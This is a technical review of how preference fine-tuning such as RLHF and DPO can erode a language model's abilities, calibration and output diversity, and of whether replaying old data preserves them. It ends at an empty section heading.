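# What preference fine-tuning erodes in language models, and whether replay preserves it

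## How preference fine-tuning works and what it can take away

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Nearly every chat assistant goes through it. It makes answers more helpful, but researchers have also reported lower scores on some tests, confidence that no longer matches accuracy, and answers that all sound alike. A common remedy is replay, also known as rehearsal, which mixes old training data, or a stand-in for it, into the new training. Whether replay preserves what a model would otherwise lose depends on the kind of loss, and therefore on how the training works.

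### The stages of training

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given the line "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may continue with "Canberra", with "Sydney" (a common mistake), or with more quiz questions, because each of these follows such a line somewhere in ordinary text. Developers then train the model to imitate example answers to instructions, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference fine-tuning comes next and trains the model on comparisons between answers.

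Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, first trained the 32-billion-parameter version on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text, followed by a shorter stage on maths, code and question answering, and then one on long documents. They deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the shorter stage, so even this "base" model had already been trained on text like an assistant's. To make the Instruct version, they took a sibling model that already had supervised training in long reasoning and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning on chat, maths and code.

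In many of the answer pairs used in Olmo's preference stage, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. In others, a GPT model judged the answers. No person chose between the answers in any pair. The term "human preferences" is often a loose description of the data used in such training.

### The RLHF and DPO objectives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the older of the two main methods, and the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. The usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.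 The language model then trains to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as follows:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$. The reward model $r_\phi$, with its own weights $\phi$, gives each answer a numerical score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers.

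The second half of the formula penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model from which this stage started. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every answer, and it grows as the new model favours answers to which the old one gave little probability. $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalises this divergence.

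Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it was fitted to, and without the penalty the language model could collapse onto a few high-reward answers. But training computes the penalty only on the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains no French to translate, the objective does not directly preserve the model's ability to translate French.

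Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best possible solution to the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model and one earns a reward one unit higher, that answer ends up almost three times as probable as the other at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as probable at $\beta=0.1$.

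The same formula, rearranged, expresses the reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and $Z(x)$ cancels out of any comparison between two answers to one prompt. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

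In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts with paired answers, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fraction $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's, and the pairs the model still ranks wrongly carry the most weight.

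The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so a model can also lower it by making rejected answers less probable while the probability of preferred ones stays the same. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, observed this in a four-billion-parameter model, where more than 96% of the gap came from suppressing rejected answers. Yuan's training included an extra term that held the probability of preferred answers steady, so this share may well differ under plain DPO.

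### Catastrophic forgetting

The worry that new training destroys old learning predates chat assistants. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones and to 1% after five more. By 15 trials the network could produce none of the old answers. People who learn two overlapping lists of word pairs also forget the first list, but gradually.

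This loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Training on the twos moves the weights to values that suit the twos, and nothing in the procedure checks whether those values still suit the ones.

Hetherington and Seidenberg tested how much a network had really forgotten by timing how long it took to relearn the old material. Often it relearned very quickly, even though its answers had suggested total loss. French adds that later work found cases where the forgetting was not this shallow. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a remedy Hetherington proposed, which is to train the network beforehand on a large body of similar items. Language models have had this kind of preparation, on trillions of tokens, before fine-tuning starts,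 so the 1989 network is a poor guide to how much they will forget.

*A continual learning survey* (2019) sorts the remedies into three families:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training, and fairly small amounts can be enough because, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains, learning something is usually harder than keeping it.
- Penalties on change pull the weights back towards their old values or, in the functional version that *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes, keep the network's outputs close to its old outputs, which is roughly what the KL term in RLHF does.
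- Separate parameters give each task its own part of the network, so that training on a new task leaves the old task's weights alone.

Replay can be adapted for cases where the old data are no longer available. In 1995 Robins fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs into the new training data. This reduced forgetting, though less than replaying the original data did. Self-generated replay applies the same idea to language models, which developers train on text sampled from the earlier model.

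### Erased, hidden or deliberately changed

Preference fine-tuning can change at least four things about a model: its capabilities, its calibration, the diversity of its outputs, and behaviours such as refusing, flattering or insulting. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often summarise it as expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Output diversity is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning.

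For each of these, a change may mean that something is erased, so that no prompt and no brief retraining brings it back. It may be hidden, meaning that it survives in the network but ordinary prompts do not bring it out. Or the developers may have changed it deliberately. The question about Australia's capital shows the differences:

| | Erased | Hidden | Deliberately changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | No form of the question brings out "Canberra" | The plain question gets "Sydney", a multiple-choice version gets "Canberra" | A tutoring company trains the model to give a hint instead of the name |
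| Calibration | The model gives 99% confidence to "Canberra" and "Sydney" alike, and nothing inside it separates the two cases | Confidence is too high throughout, but "Canberra" still gets more than "Sydney", so a correction can fix the numbers | Developers train the model to drop "probably" and name the city flatly |
| Diversity | Every request for a sentence about the capital gets the same sentence, whatever the prompt | One sentence dominates, but a request for ten different ones brings the others back | Developers want "Sydney" out of the mix of answers |
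| Behaviour | The model never mocks the person asking, in any context | The mockery returns when the prompt looks like an internet forum | Developers train against the mockery |

The last column overlaps with the other two because a developer's intention doesn't determine what training changes inside the network. Training against mockery might erase the model's ability to mock or only hide it. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which developers do not intend erasure. They may want a model to retain the information that half of all people believe some misconception, without asserting the misconception in half of its answers.

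Test scores can easily make a change in answer format look like a loss of ability. Yuan ran DPO on an instruction-tuned model and tested it on narrow tasks about company filings. Partway through training, accuracy at extracting details from a filing appeared to fall to 61.6%, because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accuracy was 98.8% when the scorer accepted both. On another task, sorting questions into five categories, the same scorer recorded a real fall of 30 points by the end of training. That fall shows that the answers got worse, but not whether training erased the ability or only hid it.

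*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, separated the two kinds of text well even though the models' own answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse on average, and in the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change came during SFT, not the preference step. Post-training can also improve answers. When asked whether negated statements were true, several base models answered poorly although probes could read the truth from their activity almost perfectly, and post-training fixed the answers.

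Preferred answers in training data tend to be longer, so models learn to ramble. To counter this in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens. They accepted lower maths scores at the DPO stage because their own testers almost always preferred the shorter answers. Judged by a maths benchmark alone, this deliberate change would have looked like a loss of ability. The model with shorter answers was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning and performed better after it.

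### Loss compared with which model?

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the drop in other abilities that comes with alignment training. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT team, says a capability has a performance tax if the aligned model scores lower on it than the unaligned pretrained model. He also suggests measuring the tax by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the pretrained model's score. If it must generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

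The alignment tax can be negative, meaning that alignment improves a model's performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that a prompt designed to make models helpful, honest and harmless lowered small models' scores on two Python coding tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The experiment did not involve preference training.

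Leike's baseline for the alignment tax is the base model, and Ouyang and colleagues likewise measured their losses against GPT-3. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the term more narrowly, for the drop from the instruction-tuned model to the model after RLHF. Their figure leaves out any loss from instruction tuning, which a comparison with the base model would include, so the two figures can differ even for the same model. Lin and colleagues also treat the tax as inherently catastrophic forgetting, but a lower score alone doesn't establish that forgetting caused the drop.

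Olmo 3 Instruct shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The table gives its scores after each training stage on PopQA, which tests factual recall, and AlpacaEval, in which a model judges the quality of chat answers.

| Test and model size | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, 32 billion parameters | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| PopQA, 7 billion parameters | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
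| AlpacaEval, 32 billion parameters | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The larger model's final PopQA score was 1.3 points above its SFT score but 3.5 points below its DPO score. The smaller model's final score was below both. In both sizes, recall rose during the preference step and fell during the reinforcement learning that followed, so someone who compared only the first and last columns of the 7B row could easily attribute the loss to the wrong stage. The AlpacaEval row shows a loss only when measured from an already aligned model, because later training removed part of what preference fine-tuning had added.

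Trained models are hard to compare with base models, which often need examples in the prompt to answer in the required format. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) supply such examples to base models and compare each trained model with the checkpoint it started from. They measure sample-wise forgetting, the share of test items that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly after it. Average accuracy can miss this, since a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others keeps the same score. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests add noise, which Harmon and colleagues estimate and subtract. They caution that even the corrected figure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

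### Four views of the loss

Researchers explain these changes in four main ways. One view is that preference fine-tuning overwrites earlier abilities, much as training a network on sums with a two overwrote the sums with a one it had learned before. Another is that the net loss is small and happens mostly before the preference step, during instruction tuning. A third is that abilities and behaviours survive in the network but ordinary prompts no longer bring them out. The fourth is that answers narrow as a direct result of the objective, which moves probability towards whatever earns the most reward.

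## The case that alignment overwrites earlier abilities

According to the overwriting view, preference fine-tuning changes weights that earlier skills also depend on, and the preference data includes nothing to preserve those skills. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states this view most strongly, describing the old knowledge as "destroyed" and the loss as irreversible without retraining.

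### How training one skill can damage another

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ measure a model's errors at an old skill, such as translating French, and let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the preference loss. The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla L$, is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training steps in the opposite direction. A small step of size $\eta$ against the preference gradient changes the old loss by about

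$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_{\text{old}},\nabla L_{\text{new}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. If they point broadly the same way, the dot product is positive and the model gets better at French as a side effect. If they oppose each other, it is negative and the model's French gets worse, which researchers call gradient interference. Preference fine-tuning never computes $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$, so small declines in French can add up uncorrected over many steps.

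The expected interference depends on how much the skills share. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* reports that a search of models' weights and internal activity found no region that governs only safe behaviour. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour. The conflict between safety and general ability may still be uneven across the network. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures it separately in each attention head, one of the many small units that relate the words of a text to one another. The scale runs from 0, where the safety and general-ability gradients point the same way, to 1, where they point in opposite directions.

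Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats safety and each ability as directions in a model's internal activity, and defines the tax rate for an ability as the squared cosine of the angle between them. The rate is 0 when the directions are at right angles. Because the cosine is squared, the rate is 1 whether they point the same way or opposite ways. It therefore measures how strongly safety and the ability are linked, but not whether improving one would help or harm the other. Young's theory also predicts that accidental overlap shrinks as models get wider, because unrelated directions have more room, while overlap that comes from the tasks themselves remains. Young ran no experiments to test this.

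### The losses in InstructGPT

The best-known evidence for overwriting comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who in 2022 trained GPT-3 with RLHF at three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Their data was more than 96% English. Of the prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% were requests for open-ended writing and only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text. The training therefore included little that would preserve French translation or reading comprehension, and both got worse.

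The table gives the largest model's scores on four public tests. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and many of DROP's questions need counting or comparison. Both use F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation. "With examples" means the prompt included a few solved cases.

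| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
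| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, without | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Even with examples in the prompt, the model scored almost 18 points lower on SQuADv2 and 13 lower on translation after RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already lowered several of the scores, but the difference between the table's SFT and RLHF columns doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because RLHF started from a different model. The SFT model in the table was trained on the example answers for 16 epochs. The model used to start RLHF was trained on them for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, so even the plain RLHF model had received a little replay.

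The losses did not shrink as models grew. With examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 10.8 points on SQuADv2 and the 175-billion-parameter model lost 17.8. Young's theory predicts that losses from accidental overlap shrink with size, but three models trained with different settings are a weak test of it.

### Adding pretraining text to RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to add a term to the objective that keeps training the model on its old data. In the notation used above for RLHF, the model now maximises

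$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, adds a gradient that plain RLHF lacks, and it grows as the model gives higher probability to text from GPT-3's pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}$. Ouyang and colleagues named the method PPO-ptx, after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's fit to pretraining text often got worse during training.

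PPO-ptx raised the largest model's scores on all four tests, and on HellaSwag the model surpassed GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues list DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as tests on which it still lagged, but at this size the SQuADv2 gap remained only when the prompt had no examples. Without examples, the DROP score regained only about 2 of the 14 points lost. In the 6-billion-parameter model, that score fell slightly, from 12.3 to 10.6.

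They tested values of $\gamma$ on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recovery on those two tests is partly due to tuning. The recovery on HellaSwag and translation is better evidence that the pretraining text protected more general abilities.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as adding the pretraining term. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its default, and computed the penalty against the original GPT-3. SQuADv2 and DROP scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, whereas the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. This difference is some of the best support for the overwriting view, because it suggests that preserving old abilities requires training on data that exercises them.

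Adding pretraining text had little effect on how often labellers preferred the model's answers, although the larger models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. It reduced truthfulness more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, plain RLHF raised the smallest model's share of true answers from 31% to 55%, but with pretraining text the share was 30%. Pretraining text also contains these misconceptions, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that replaying it may bring back behaviour that developers want to remove.

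Longer training also eroded the benefit of PPO-ptx. When the smallest model was trained for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. Lin and colleagues likewise found in their RLHF experiments that higher reward came with more forgetting.

### Which preference pairs do the damage

InstructGPT shows that old data can protect old skills. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (August 2026) looked for the new data that harm those skills. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers had already trained both models on preference data, so the results show the harm done by a further round.

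They measure forgetting as the drop in a model's average score across five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions), ARC-Challenge (reasoning), HumanEval (code) and GSM8K (maths). They also measure alignment gain as the rise in the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

Their theory starts from the gradient of the DPO loss:

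$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the gap $\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$ from the DPO loss. Each pair updates the model in a direction that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The update is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the model learns the pair. Kim and colleagues attribute harmful updates to three properties of pairs.

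One is the reference margin, the difference in average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the two answers. They argue that if the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, more training changes its parameters but teaches it little, and that if it strongly favours the rejected answer, training has to reverse a strong preference. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Before training, $m$ is zero for every pair, so the formula gives all pairs the same weight whatever their reference margin.

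The argument about length is tighter. Kim and colleagues split the gap into two parts:

$$m=\bar r\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Here $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average changes in log-probability per token for the preferred and rejected answers, $\bar r$ is the mean of the two, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1. The second part is zero, because the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. The first part is 20, which at $\beta=0.1$ cuts the loss on this pair from 0.69 to 0.13.

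The last property is how much vocabulary a preference pair shares with the kind of general data that the developers want to protect. Kim and colleagues expect that when the vocabulary overlaps, training on both kinds of data updates the same weights, and so the updates conflict.

To test these ideas, they sorted the pairs by each property, divided them into five equal groups, and trained a separate Llama model on each group. Forgetting rose with the reference margin's risk score, from 0.08 points in the safest group to 0.84 in the fourth and 3.48 in the riskiest. For length it rose less steadily, from 0.38 to 2.19. Vocabulary made no clear difference to forgetting, which was 0.95 in the least similar group and 0.85 in the most similar, so if gradients do conflict, shared vocabulary is a poor predictor of where. Alignment gain, however, fell from 3.80 in the least similar group to 1.67 in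 the most similar.

The BALIGN method combines the three scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. The table shows forgetting in points, with alignment gain in brackets.

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 (3.76) | 2.09 (3.16) | 0.86 (4.61) |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 (8.67) | 1.08 (7.00) | 0.93 (10.82) |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 (3.33) | 1.13 (1.92) | 0.38 (3.39) |
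| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 (8.06) | 0.70 (3.46) | 0.13 (8.37) |

Training on a random 5% of the preference pairs removed between half and four-fifths of the forgetting. It also cut training from about 1,000 updates to about 50, which suggests that much of the forgetting comes from the amount of training. BALIGN did better than random selection in every comparison, but for Llama on harmlessness the difference in forgetting was only 0.15 points. There, its clearer advantage was that the model learned more of the preferences.

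### Removing the overlapping part of the gradient

If interference causes the losses, removing the part of each update that overlaps with older skills should prevent them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried this with DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Every five steps, they computed one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, using at most 200 examples for each. They then subtracted from each safety gradient the part that lay along the other two gradients.

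Plain DPO, without this correction, lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 67.3 to 41.2 on IFEval and from 71.1 to 66.2 on MMLU. With the correction, the scores were 63.8 and 71.6. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only about one point on IFEval and almost nothing on MMLU under plain DPO. Evidently, the same kind of training on the same data can seriously damage one model while barely affecting another.

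A further test on Qwen makes it less likely that the correction works just by weakening the updates. Plain DPO halved the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 3.3 to 1.6. Protecting only the truthfulness direction brought the score back to 3.2, compared with 1.9 for the helpfulness direction alone. The choice of direction mattered, as the interference account predicts, but the differences are one or two questions in a hundred.

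The correction lowered Llama's score for resisting harmful requests on the StrongReject test from 97.7 after plain DPO to 85.9, so some of the recovery may reflect weaker safety training. On Qwen the same score rose from 63.6 to 72.6. Besides interference, Sun and colleagues list poorly chosen data, badly set refusals and the sensitivity of the tests themselves as possible contributors to the alignment tax.

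*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, and let the columns of $K$ be the activations it receives on general tasks. If training changes $W$ by a $\Delta$ with $\Delta K=0$, then $(W+\Delta)K=WK$, so the layer's output on those tasks stays the same. According to Young, the method lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in maths and coding.

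Fine-tuning can weaken earlier preferences as well as abilities. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines models trained with DPO several times, each time with a different aim. Earlier preferences sometimes weakened, sometimes held steady and sometimes grew stronger, depending on how the aims were related, how strong the training signal was and which aim came first. The dot product between gradients can have either sign, so these mixed results fit the interference account better than the claim that new training always destroys old learning.

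### A lower score is not proof of a lost ability

All of this evidence comes from test scores, and a score can fall even if the model keeps the ability being tested. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and two related methods lowered scores on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Some answers gave the content of an option instead of choosing one, and others were apologies for not knowing. The paper attributes this to forgotten knowledge of the task's format and a poorer understanding of questions. The apologies could equally mean that tuning made the model more cautious about questions it can still answer.

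The losses in Kim and colleagues' experiments also vary with how each test is scored. After DPO on all the helpfulness pairs, Llama lost 9.9 points on IFEval, 8.6 on GSM8K and 3.7 on HumanEval, which score text the model writes. It lost only 2.6 on MMLU and 2.1 on ARC-Challenge, where the scorer compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed options. Training may erode knowledge less than maths, but one would also expect this pattern if training had changed how the model writes more than what it can do.

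InstructGPT's results are mixed evidence for overwriting. On DROP, adding solved examples to the prompt cut the gap between GPT-3 and the plain RLHF model from 14.5 points to 7.5, so much of that loss probably came from not answering in the expected form. On translation, the examples barely helped, reducing the gap from 14.8 points to 13.4. The success of PPO-ptx doesn't settle whether RLHF without pretraining text erases abilities or only makes them harder to reach, because adding that text could prevent the fall in scores in either case. There is separate evidence that many abilities persist after their scores have dropped.

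Yuan's experiment with company filings tracked a loss as it developed. By the end of training, the model had lost 30 points at sorting questions, but only 0.6 at extracting details and 3.5 at writing commands for a software tool. The preference data included neither sorting nor extraction, so a lack of examples to protect those abilities cannot by itself explain why only sorting collapsed. Yuan trained just 0.034% of the model's parameters, so changing very few weights can cause a large fall.

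At the worst point, about a fifth of the sorting answers were labels the model had made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", in the same style as the real ones. By the end of training, that share had fallen to about a tenth, although the model had seen no examples of the sorting task in the meantime, so it had evidently not lost the list of valid labels permanently. Over the whole run, however, the share of answers with a valid but wrong label rose from at most about 6% to 26%. Finding out whether that part of the loss was permanent would require other prompts or a brief retraining.

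## The case that little is lost, and most of it before the preference step

Many of the losses described so far come from researchers' own training runs, often on one narrow kind of data. Models that developers have tuned, tested and released tend to look better. They lose some of the base model's abilities, but the loss is modest on most subjects, and they often gain at least as much. The few experiments that compare training stages also find more damage from instruction tuning than from preference fine-tuning.

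### Counting losses question by question

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they were trained from, on close to 100 sets of questions. They measured both sample-wise forgetting, $F$, and its reverse, backward transfer, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards.

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Random picks are wrong $k-1$ times as often as they are right, so a model with accuracy $a$ must have been lucky on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. Their corrected measure subtracts the forgetting they would expect from luck alone:

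$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\Big(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\ 0\Big)$$

The fraction is the share of lucky answers before training, and it is multiplied by the error rate after training. The correction for backward transfer is the same number.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test before and after training, but 10% of the questions flip from right to wrong and another 10% flip from wrong to right. Dividing the 20% error rate by the three wrong options gives the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 20% error rate gives 1.3 points of forgetting by chance. The other 8.7 points or so are forgetting that is not visible in the unchanged average.

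The same assumptions set a ceiling, because a model can't forget an answer that it only guessed:

$$F_{\max}=\max\Big(\frac{k\,a_{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\ 0\Big)$$

In the example the ceiling is 73.3%, so the model has lost about an eighth of what it knew.

The correction is probably too small because it assumes that questions the model guessed correctly are no more likely than others to go wrong after training. A model that had to guess once may well have to guess again, and a random pick among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, luck explains 5 of the 10 points in the example. As a check, Harmon and colleagues also counted only the questions on which two runs of the same model agreed. The pattern across models stayed much the same, though the size of the losses is less certain.

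The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would flip a few of them. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning left INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, largely unchanged. It still showed 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer, which gives an idea of how many answers flip by chance.

### Losses by stage and subject

The table gives the corrected totals in percentage points. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10 points and moderate from 10 to 20.

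| Training | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 to 32 billion parameters | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5 Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Base model to chat model | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3 to 32 billion | 6.7 to 8.5 | 8.2 to 11.0 |
| Base model to chat model | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 |
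| Base model to reasoning model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4 to 9.3 | 10.0 to 15.4 |
| Chat model to reasoning model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, five models | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
| Large-scale reasoning training, varied data | OpenThinker, three models | 2.9 to 12.6 | 5.3 to 9.7 |
| Large-scale reasoning training, only maths or code | OpenMath2 and two Nemotron code models | 14.9 to 28.8 | 4.2 to 6.7 |

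The chat models gained slightly more than they lost. Llama 3.1 lost 7.3 points on multiple-choice maths and gained 19.3. Forgetting fell slightly with size, from 8.5 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model to 6.7 in the largest. Earlier studies of continual learning mostly reported heavy forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to those experiments not matching how developers train models.

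The losses were largest in two groups of tests, labelled "culture" and "knowledge", where Llama 3.1 lost 25.3 and 20.6 points respectively. But these labels are broader than what the tests measure. The culture group contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. On the much larger groups of exam questions, Llama lost 7.6 points in the liberal arts and 5.9 in science and technology.

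Both the gains and the losses partly reflect how easily a test can draw out what a model knows. Harmon and colleagues think that many of the gains came from chat models responding better to plain questions. Among the losses, some models trained on code answered with a number instead of the required letter, or embedded the answer in a Python program. Code models also appeared to forget far more when the prompt had no solved examples. Using another language model to extract the answers made the worst outlier, a maths model that sometimes produced random multilingual text, less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same.

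The breadth of the training data made a clearer difference than the training method. Models trained on varied data forgot less than those trained only on maths or code, perhaps because varied data exercises more old skills. Narrow data could also explain the large losses in some of the experiments on overwriting, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, which used only safety examples.

None of these comparisons isolates a preference step. The rows for chat models compare the base model with the released model, and the developers of both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 used preference data in between. If that stage had wiped out a large part of what the base models knew, the totals would probably show it. But the totals don't show how much of the loss came from each stage, and they miss anything that instruction tuning taught and preference training then removed. Attributing the loss to instruction tuning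 requires experiments that run the two kinds of training separately.

### Merging with the earlier model

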